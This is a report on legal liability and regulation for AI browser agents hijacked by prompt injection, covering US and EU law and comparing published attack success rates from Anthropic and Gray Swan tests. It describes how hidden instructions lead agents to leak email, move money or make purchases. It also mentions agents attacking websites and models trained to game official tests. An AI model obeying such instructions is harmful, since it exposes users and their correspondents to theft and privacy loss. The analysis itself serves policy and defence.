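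Even if an agent is a defective product, product liability may not cover the victim's loss. Section 402A covers "physical harm", and the Third Restatement, as Ausness quotes it, covers "harm to persons or property". Under the economic loss rule, courts generally don't let people use product liability to recover purely financial losses. They leave those losses to contract law, on the theory that buyers and sellers can bargain over them in advance.

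This rule would probably defeat a claim for a stolen $1,000 transfer, and perhaps one for the cost of undoing an identity theft. A leaked inbox harms the victim's privacy but causes no physical injury or property damage. Someone whose agent deleted irreplaceable files might have a stronger claim if the court accepted that files are property. The rule leaves paying users to sue under contracts that cap their claims, and the lawyer's client has no contract to sue under.

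Some courts allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of employees at a Pennsylvania medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. The state's supreme court let the employees sue for negligence because their employer had required them to hand over the data and then stored it without proper protection. A company whose agent can access a user's whole mailbox might owe a similar duty, but courts elsewhere have been less willing to allow claims for financial losses.

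The company could also blame the attacker, since a crime by someone else can break the legal connection between a defect and an injury. OpenAI makes a related argument in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is much weaker for prompt injection, because courts commonly hold a defendant responsible for a crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. An agent company expects attackers to plant hidden instructions and sometimes publishes how often they succeed. In *Dittman*, too, the thieves' crime did not excuse the employer.

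Proof may be the hardest part of a lawsuit. The user has to show that a hidden instruction existed, that the agent followed it, and that a better design would have prevented this. By the time the user sues, the attacker may have deleted the page and the company may have replaced the model. Repeating the request might not show what happened, because an agent can behave differently from one chat to the next. Lawyers can demand the company's records once a suit is under way, but few would hire expert witnesses and work for months over a $5,000 loss. Many users have also agreed to arbitration, where a victory sets no precedent.

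### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has removed several of these obstacles with its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024), and it applies to products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

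Browser agents already on sale will start out under the old rules, but a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, an update counts as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the company didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes the nature of the hazard. Giving an existing agent the ability to make payments might qualify, while retraining it to resist a new attack probably wouldn't.

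The directive resolves the dispute over whether software is a product by counting it as one, whether it is on a computer, in the cloud or on subscription. It also treats a company that provides an AI system as a manufacturer.

Under the European directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, and a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, a rule close to comment l. Companies must also allow for some human error. The directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration, but a court could easily apply the same idea to a user who approves an agent's fortieth request without reading it.

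A better version of an agent isn't enough by itself to prove that the old one was defective. A company such as Anthropic can therefore release an improved model without admitting that the last one was unacceptable.

The rules on proof help injured people considerably. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a case is so technical that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. Claimants can therefore win without explaining how an AI system works internally. The company may still try to rebut these presumptions.

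An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The user's carelessness, such as failing to install a security update, can reduce it. Companies can't limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap in the terms would have no effect on a valid claim.

Companies keep one defence that could matter for prompt injection. They are not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. A company might use this defence after an entirely new kind of attack. But the defence would fail if a court saw the defect as the agent's general tendency to obey hidden instructions, because the companies themselves have described that tendency for years. Member states may also remove the defence for particular types of product.

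### Which losses count in Europe

Under the European Union directive, individuals can claim for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial losses or invasions of privacy by themselves. The table assumes that a court has found the hijacked agent defective.

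| What the hijacked agent does | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| Deletes a user's only copies of family photographs | The user can claim, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes photographs that the user can download again for free | Usually no loss to claim |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No claim |
| Sends €1,000 from a bank account to a thief | Probably no claim |
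| Forwards private emails to a stranger | No claim for the leak itself |
| Forwards private emails, and the victim develops a diagnosed psychiatric illness | Possible claim for personal injury |

Someone whose agent corrupts their holiday photographs may therefore have a better claim than someone whose agent empties their savings account. The directive's preamble describes pure economic loss as outside its scope, and even if savings count as property, a thief who moves the money has not damaged or destroyed anything. The exclusion for professional data also covers data used only partly for work, such as a contacts list that contains both friends and clients.

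In CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), the law professor Christoph Busch considers a money transfer triggered by prompt injection and finds little specific guidance in European consumer law on who should bear the loss. He expects product liability rules to play a part. Those rules seem unlikely to do much to recover the stolen money, so the victim would depend mainly on the bank's duty to refund unauthorised payments. A person whose emails leaked could seek compensation under data protection law, but would have to show that someone had broken that law, not just that the agent was defective.

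For losses the directive covers, a court would also presume a defect if the injured person showed that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. The company could rebut that presumption. How much this helps against an agent company depends on whether public authorities have written a requirement that prompt injection would breach.

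## The view that public authorities should set a minimum

Governments set minimum safety standards for many products that buyers can't test for themselves. New cars in the United States have had to include seat belts since 1968. Electrical appliances sold in the European Union must protect people from shocks, and a drug company must convince a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it.

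In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law didn't require safety tests, so the government prosecuted the company for mislabelling. Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In response to the deaths, Congress passed a stricter law on medicines in 1938.

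People can't tell from using a browser agent whether it is safe. If attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time, an agent that meets ten of them has about a 90 per cent chance of resisting them all. In that case, its user would see nothing wrong and might reasonably conclude that the agent was secure.

A legal minimum would also cover the people whose messages sit in the user's inbox, who have no contract and no setting to change. It would relieve some of the pressure on careful companies too. If the law made every agent ask before sending files to a new address, no company would lose customers by asking.

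### Supporters and opponents

The organisations closest to this view have asked for clearer rules and safer designs, but they haven't proposed a limit on attack success rates. BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe, includes "Clarify AI contracting rules" in its checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It estimates that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, but that figure covers commercial practices in general and is little guide to the harm from hijacked agents. The Portuguese consumer group DECO goes a little further in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025), which calls for "fairness by design and by default" and for changes to the burden of proof. For a browser agent, fairness by default would presumably mean starting users on the safer settings.

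In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), policy adviser at the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that European lawmakers keep asking people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. The main example is addictive features such as autoplay. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, considered making companies turn these features off by default for everyone. It rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models, and proposed an off switch instead. The article leaves AI agents for separate analysis, but its argument is at least as strong for prompt injection, because people can't see a hidden instruction the way they can see a video start playing by itself.

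Christoph Busch makes the most direct case for this view in his paper for CERRE. He points out that European law protects consumers from manipulative design but does not similarly protect the agents acting for them. He wants rules proportionate to the risk, with lighter duties for an agent that asks about every step than for one that acts alone. He accepts that early rules might suit the technology badly, but thinks waiting is more dangerous. Europe's main laws on online platforms came after a few companies had come to dominate the market, when changing their behaviour was already difficult and costly.

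Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is more suspicious of regulation. On 15 September 2026 he told an audience at Georgetown University that AI companies seeking new rules were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He was giving a personal opinion, a week after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development and permission for rivals to coordinate it. His argument also applies to browser security, though that wasn't his subject. A security audit may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs Google, and the start-up has far fewer customers to spread the cost over.

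Ten days later, at a Reuters event in Austin, Ferguson said that the country should look to existing laws before seeking new ones. He also objected to describing AI agents as if they had wills of their own. Speaking about agents that had attacked websites, he said that in many cases they did so because someone had instructed them to, and that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," as quoted by Bolt (2026) in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*.

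This reasoning is harder to apply to a hijacked inbox, where a thief gave the agent the harmful instruction. The thief should certainly be held responsible if anyone can find him. But an agent, unlike a hammer, can take orders from a stranger, and blaming the thief doesn't settle how well the company should have built the agent to resist him.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, disagrees with his approach. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to help regulate AI. Their disagreement depends partly on how much the FTC can do with its existing powers.

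### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It once interpreted "unfair" broadly, and in 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The *Washington Post* warned that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny", and Congress restricted the agency's powers (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026).

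Since 1994 the FTC Act has allowed the agency to call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

Suppose an agent has 5 million users, 1 in 100 of them meets an attack each year, and 1 per cent of those attacks succeed. Attackers then hijack 500 users' agents a year. If each victim loses $2,000, the losses total $1 million a year.

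The loss averages only 20 cents per user, but it probably counts as substantial. The FTC said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that a small harm to many people can be enough, and here several hundred people suffer a large one. The agency would have more trouble acting before anyone had lost money. In 2016 a federal appeals court doubted, in a preliminary order, that an injury with a low likelihood could count as "likely". A company might cite that order and its own 1 per cent rate. The FTC could reply that, even at a low rate per attack, 50,000 attacks will almost certainly injure somebody.

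Users can reasonably avoid the injury by keeping the agent out of their accounts, but only if they know why they should. The FTC faced a similar problem in its 1984 decision on International Harvester, which had sold tractors that could spray burning fuel at a driver who opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot. About a dozen people had been seriously burned, at least one fatally, across more than a million tractors. The FTC found that the company had acted unfairly by not warning farmers adequately, since they couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about and a warning would have cost little. A very low accident rate therefore doesn't excuse a failure to warn. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a better position than International Harvester because they have described prompt injection publicly, though a user who has read only their terms would not have seen those descriptions.

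The people who write to the user can't avoid the injury. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a website that let customers create cheques without properly verifying that they owned the accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The company was liable even though the victims had never been its customers and the fraudsters were also to blame. The divorce lawyer's client might have more protection under this law than under product liability, which mostly excludes financial losses.

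The third condition requires comparing costs. In the example, a confirmation step for new recipients might prevent 400 of the 500 hijackings, saving $800,000 a year at a cost of $300,000 in users' time. Leaving it out would look unfair. If a better model then cut the attacks' success rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, there would be only five victims a year, and the same step would prevent about $8,000 of losses for $300,000. Under the unfairness test, whether a 1 per cent success rate is acceptable therefore depends on how many attacks there are, how much each one costs and what a further safeguard would cost.

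Ferguson reads the test narrowly. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson wanted proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool because others might misuse it. The FTC later cancelled the order under his leadership.

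A case about prompt injection would be stronger than the one against Rytr because the product would have harmed its own users through a weakness its maker had already described. On Ferguson's reading, though, the FTC would probably still want to find actual victims, which is hard because leaks leave so little trace.

### Wyndham and LabMD

Two court decisions show what the FTC can demand when it thinks a company's security is inadequate.

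Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC accused Wyndham of basic failures, such as storing card details in readable text and using passwords that were easy to guess. Wyndham replied that the agency had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what standard to meet.

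In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for the FTC on both points. It held that the three-part test gave Wyndham enough notice, because a company can compare the likely harm to consumers at its current level of security with the cost of doing better. The court found that Wyndham had even less excuse after the second break-in, and that the hackers' crimes didn't protect the company because they were foreseeable. An agent company that found an attack in its own testing and delayed an inexpensive fix would be in a similar position. But Wyndham's alleged failures were elementary, and a company that uses the best known defences against prompt injection could fairly say that it had not made such basic mistakes.

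The second case concerned LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, and the program exposed a document with information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it told the company to replace its whole security programme without specifying what the new one should do, so a judge couldn't have determined whether LabMD had obeyed. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair. The FTC has since written more detailed security orders.

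After *LabMD*, an FTC order requiring "reasonable protection against prompt injection" would be vulnerable on appeal. An order would be much more likely to survive if it required the agent to ask the user before forwarding mail to a new address, or required the company to run a specified test every month and withdraw any version that failed. The FTC would have to know enough about agents to choose such terms, and to change them when attackers changed their methods.

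Even a well-written FTC order binds only the company that receives it, and it usually comes after customers have been harmed. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, though it can seek large penalties if the company breaks an order. Other companies can learn from the order what the agency expects, as Wyndham's competitors did, but they have no duty to follow it.

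At the end of September 2026, the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, along with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency planned to compel testimony from executives, and calls this the first official American enforcement action on rogue AI agents. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls and the handling of consumers' data. Both are relevant to browser agents, but the inquiry became more urgent because of a different kind of incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

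### Claims that an agent is safe

The FTC can also act against deception. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of falsely claiming to offer end-to-end encryption while it held keys that could decrypt customers' meetings. The agency didn't need to show that anyone had spied on a meeting. Zoom settled and agreed to improve its security programme.

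A company that advertised its browser agent as "safe from hidden instructions" would run the same risk unless it had evidence for the promise. A test in which no attack succeeded wouldn't be enough, because it covers only the attacks that were tried. Even an accurate figure can mislead. Anthropic's perfect coding result for Opus 4.6 would have done so if the company had published only that result.

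Deception law leaves a large gap, however. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic admit that the problem remains, so nobody can easily accuse them of hiding it. A company that publishes no attack rate makes no claim about it that could prove false. If the FTC enforced only the rules on deception, the most open company might face the most legal risk. The prosecutors in the Massengill case had a similar problem, since they could punish the company for the word on the label but not for failing to test the drug.

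Ferguson suggested that the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also reach AI developers, according to Hennis (2026) in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. Requiring disclosure would help people whose agents had already leaked their data. It would do less for a customer choosing an agent, who needs to know beforehand how often the attacks work.

### European contract law

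The European Union already gives consumers a right to a certain level of security in digital services. Under the Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 2022, a service must be as secure as is normal for services of its type and as the consumer can reasonably expect, taking the company's public statements into account. If a service falls short, consumers can demand that the company fix it. If the company doesn't, they can pay less or end the contract. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for their personal data instead of money.

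A company may provide less security than this only if it tells the consumer exactly which feature falls short and the consumer "expressly and separately" accepts it when making the contract. The company would need something like a separate box to tick, next to a statement that a hostile email could make the agent forward the user's messages, because a sentence in the general terms isn't enough.

Under the directive, the more careful companies set the standard for everyone, provided that somebody tests the products in a comparable way. An agent company could argue that it doesn't need the box because every browser agent is vulnerable to some degree, which makes some vulnerability normal for the type. That argument weakens as the best products improve. If one company's agent fails 0.3 per cent of the time and another's fails 20 per cent of the time on the same test, the second company will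 struggle to call its agent normal.

The remedies do little for a user whose inbox has leaked. A repair can't retrieve the emails, and a partial refund of a $20 subscription won't pay for a lawyer. The directive leaves compensation for further losses largely to national law.

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 frees consumers from standard terms that, contrary to good faith, heavily favor the company. Its list of suspect terms includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a company performs badly, so a European court might well refuse to enforce a $100 cap on liability against someone whose agent had leaked a folder of tax records. Consumer groups can also challenge such terms before anyone is harmed. But striking out the cap would not limit how often an agent may fail, and the directive generally doesn't let judges decide whether a service is worth its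 price, as long as the contract describes it clearly.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a minimum security standard for browser agents. It covers devices, software, and the remote processing a product needs to work. An agent in a browser or extension would seem to qualify, along with the company's cloud model, which the agent can't work without.

Companies must assess the security risks of their products and design the products accordingly. They must also sell each product with a "secure by default configuration", limit what an attacker can reach, and warn users of foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches of these requirements.

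The Act treats browsers as important products. A company that makes one may certify its own compliance only if it follows official European standards or an equivalent. Otherwise, an outside body has to check the product. Comet is a browser, so it would fall under this stricter procedure. A Chrome extension isn't itself a browser, so its maker could probably assess it alone. Two agents with the same access to the same mailbox could therefore face different checks.

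It isn't clear what "secure by default" means for an agent. A regulator could take it to mean that the agent must start logged out, or ask before it sends money or files. A company could answer that automatic approval is secure enough if its tests show few successful attacks. The Act also forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but this requirement depends on the company's risk assessment. Regulators will more likely apply it to particular attacks that a company has found and not fixed than read it literally, which might rule out every browser agent because all of them can in principle follow a hidden instruction.

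Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, and products already on sale by then are exempt unless the company later substantially modifies them. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even to older products. A company that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give them more detail within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users.

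Lawmakers wrote the reporting rule with ordinary software bugs in mind. If an attacker sends the same hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes and it works in 50 of them, the company should probably report it. It is less clear whether the company should report a single success that nobody can reproduce. Still, the rule would give authorities evidence about real attacks that companies' laboratory tests cannot supply.

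### Acceptable risk under the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system to reduce each danger through design as far as is technically feasible, control the dangers it can't remove, and continue until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable".

The article doesn't specify who makes the judgement. The duty falls on the provider, so the provider judges first, and a public authority can challenge that judgement later. EU law on medical devices uses almost the same phrase, but for riskier devices an independent body reviews the manufacturer's reasoning before sale. For most high-risk AI systems, the provider checks its own compliance.

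The article does, however, require testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which amounts to an acceptance criterion. The company still chooses the measure and the limit, but it must do so before it sees the results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements about browser agents contain no such commitment.

Browser agents mostly fall outside Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. Email and shopping aren't on the list, even though an agent sold for those purposes may have access to far more of a person's life than a program that sorts job applications.

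A customer can sometimes move an agent into the high-risk category by changing its purpose. Hennis explains that an employer who sets up a general-purpose agent to rank job candidates may take on the provider's duties. This makes some sense for hiring decisions, but it would be an odd way to deal with prompt injection, because the employer can't retrain the model.

The Act puts separate duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice under which they set acceptance criteria for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. These criteria concern very large-scale harm, so a company can comply without setting any limit on how often strangers may take over a customer's browser.

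### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer law that explicitly addresses AI agents. Its explanatory memorandum says the current rules predate the attention economy and in-app purchases. The proposal would replace a directive, which each member state writes into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in all of them.

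The part that matters most for agents is Article 26. It applies to companies that offer consumers software able to make contracts on their behalf. The first time consumers use such an agent, they would have to choose expressly among three settings, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
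- It asks only about contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
- It never asks.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. If they asked for confirmation, the agent would have to show them the main facts about the purchase before they commit.

The third setting is a concession to people who think adults should decide for themselves. But if the agent's provider is paid for suggesting a contract, or has some other conflict of interest involving the seller, the proposal requires the agent to disclose this and ask for confirmation even if the consumer has turned confirmations off. The Commission evidently thinks people can't consent in advance to a bias they don't know about.

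The same reasoning could apply to hijacking, since people don't know about a hidden instruction either. But none of the duties described in the William Fry article concerns security, and none would require a company to measure or publish how often attacks succeed. The memorandum's list of subjects for new rules includes manipulative design and unfair contracts, but not the security of agents.

Asking consumers to confirm contracts would stop some attacks. If a hidden instruction told an agent to buy a €400 phone for a thief, a consumer who had chosen to approve every contract could refuse. If the consumer had chosen to approve only contracts above €500, the agent could buy the phone without asking. A thief who knew that people commonly choose round numbers as limits could keep the price of each purchase just below them.

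Article 26 covers even less of the harm an agent can do in a bank account or an inbox. It excludes financial services, so an agent making investments in a consumer's account would not have to offer the three settings. An agent that forwards private emails to a stranger doesn't make a contract, so the consumer's choice about confirming contracts would not prevent the leak. The Commission designed the article to make automated shopping fair, so these gaps are not a fault in it, but they mean the new law would not set a minimum for browser agents.

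EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for certain infringements across the EU. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned. A breach of Article 26 would automatically count as unfair, so an authority wouldn't have to prove separately that the breach had distorted anyone's decision.

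The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the regulation's text and could add a security requirement. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal's protection needs further study.

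### Whether a fixed number would last

Opponents of a legal limit can make a strong argument that the technology changes faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and the Act's main duties begin more than five years later. Anthropic had to replace its browser test within about a year.

If a legislature had capped the attack success rate at 2 per cent in November 2025, the version of Anthropic's extension released that month would have passed, although the next year's attacks succeeded against it one time in six. Official approval might have led customers to trust it more.

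Companies also adapt to official tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. An AI company could raise its score without cheating so openly, by training its model on attacks similar to those in the official test. The score could then improve much more than the agent's resistance to a new attack. Regulators who crash-test cars have an easier job in this respect, because the hazards in a crash don't adapt to new safety features the way attackers adapt to new defences.

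Supporters of a minimum can reply that a law doesn't need to specify an acceptable failure rate. It could require companies to set their own limits before testing, use independent testers, publish the results and report real hijackings. These duties would make equal sense whether an agent fails one time in ten or one time in a million. Article 9 and the Cyber Resilience Act already contain versions of some of them.

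Such duties do go out of date more slowly, but a company can perform all of them and still sell a dangerous product. It could commission an excellent test, set its limit at 20 per cent, publish a result of 18 per cent and release the agent. To prevent this, regulators would need the power to reject a company's limit. They would then be deciding on a number again, although they could change it without new legislation. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could similarly add new manipulative design practices to a list of banned ones. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects arguments about how far the Commission may extend outright bans in this way.

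Authorities could also limit the damage an attack can do, whatever its chance of success. For example, they could bar an agent from sending money to a new recipient until the user confirms the payment outside the agent's control. This rule would still be useful after the attacks changed. It would slow down some legitimate payments, and its protection would depend on how carefully users read the confirmation. But a regulator could check compliance quickly, and a court applying *LabMD* could tell whether a company had obeyed.

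Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry applies to some of these proposals more than others. A rule about new payees would cost a small company little, while repeated testing by outside experts could be expensive. Publicly funded testers could cover some of that cost, as government institutes in Britain and the United States already did when they worked with Gray Swan on its benchmark. Publishing results costs even less, but requiring it helps customers only if they can learn something from the figures about the risk to their own accounts.

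## Whether published attack rates tell users how much risk they run

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has at least four published attack success rates, and the highest is more than thirty times the lowest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.5 per cent in a public competition run by Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7 per cent for a single attempt in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. Anthropic measured 1.4 per cent in its own browser test in November 2025, with safeguards on. When it tested the model again in August 2026 with the same safeguards, the rate was 16.7 per cent.

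These figures are all correct, but each describes different attacks under different rules, so a customer who sees only one can't tell how much the others differ from it.

### How testers arrive at a rate

A published attack rate depends on what testers count as an attack and what they count as a success. In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all the attempts, which gives 3.2 per cent across the models. Dividing by the submitted attempts would give 12.8 per cent. The lower figure makes sense for attackers who are still experimenting, but a thief who can practise on his own copy of an agent will send victims only the version that worked. Those victims may face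 a rate closer to the higher figure, or above it.

The competition also defined success strictly. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. An attack that deleted a user's files but left an obvious sign in that reply would usually count as a failure, even though the user would still have lost the files.

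Testers must also decide whether to count attacks that the agent never sees. If they plant hostile instructions on 100 pages, and the agent opens 40 of them and obeys 8, the success rate is 20 per cent of the attacks seen or 8 per cent of those planted. Anthropic counts only the attacks seen. In the August test, fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the newer models because of how it approached its tasks, so counting every planted attack would have made it look more resistant than it was.

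An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the benchmark that The Decoder describes, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The lower figure of 63 per cent suggests that the model was weak in some situations and strong in others.

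An average can hide this unevenness. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test in which the model controls a computer through its screen. Attackers had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54 per cent of all attempts succeeded. Every success came in the same scenario, where the rate works out at about 7.5 per cent.

Results also depend on whether attackers can adapt to the defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. Their own competition let participants adapt and told them more than a real attacker would usually know, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. A real attacker might still do better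 by following up after the agent replied, which the competition didn't allow. The participants also didn't seem to run out of ideas, since successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

### The August 2026 re-test

Anthropic's two browser results for Opus 4.5 differ mainly because the company changed the attacks. It also changed how it judged the results and turned on extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

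| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | A program that combined known techniques | Professional testers |
| Extended thinking | Off | On |
| Judging | An older grading model | A more capable grading system, with people reviewing the successes |
| Opus 4.5 without safeguards | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards | 1.4% | 16.7% |

According to Anthropic, the new judging counts fewer failed attacks as successes, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. Extended thinking might explain part of it. In a similar test without safeguards, a later model, Opus 4.8, obeyed 31.5 per cent of attacks with thinking on and 17.8 per cent with it off, but thinking made little difference for Opus 5.

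In the first test, the safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but in the second they stopped only about one in twenty. The most likely reason is that the November safeguards were good at recognising attacks like those in the November test. Anthropic has since widened the range of attacks that its detectors cover.

A subscriber who read the 1.4 per cent figure in November 2025 therefore learned how the extension did against one automated attacker. Nobody could have known the 16.7 per cent figure then, and some of the later attacks may not have existed yet. But Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks, so a careful reader had reason to expect a skilled person to succeed more than 1.4 per cent of the time.

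### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8 per cent of the scenarios. With safeguards, the figures fell to 0.5 per cent of attempts and 3.9 per cent of scenarios.

Anthropic's later card for Opus 5 gives a lower attack success rate for Opus 4.8 of 0.08 per cent, or one success in 1,290 attempts, with both automatic approval and the detectors that scan incoming content turned on. Opus 5 did better, with 3.7 per cent of attempts succeeding without safeguards and none succeeding in the 129 scenarios with automatic approval on.

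The same card reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks. This benchmark is smaller than the one in the later Fable 5.1 card, but both tested the Claude models without extra safeguards. All figures in the table are with extended thinking on.

| Model | Browser test, no safeguards | Browser test, automatic approval on | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 5.5% |
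| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 5.9% |

The choice of test changes which model looks safest. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of these models in the browser test without safeguards but the least resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark. Mythos 5 was far less resistant than Opus 5 in the browser test but almost level with it on the benchmark.

The gaps between companies are wider. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The other two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4 and 43.9 per cent. A single attempt against Sol worked more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in resistance. But the benchmark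 doesn't measure how well the defences built into OpenAI's browser agent work or how many attacks its users meet, so the results don't mean that those users run ten times the risk.

Opus 5 stopped every attack in Anthropic's browser test, but testers apparently hadn't designed those attacks to beat it. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card, professional testers found the attacks by working against an older model, Opus 4.7, and the company then reused them on other models. The Opus 5 card has the same number of scenarios and the same unprotected results for Opus 4.8, so Anthropic apparently used the same attacks again. They had beaten an unprotected Opus 4.8 in most scenarios, so stopping all of them is still an achievement. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a contest in which outsiders would attack that model directly.

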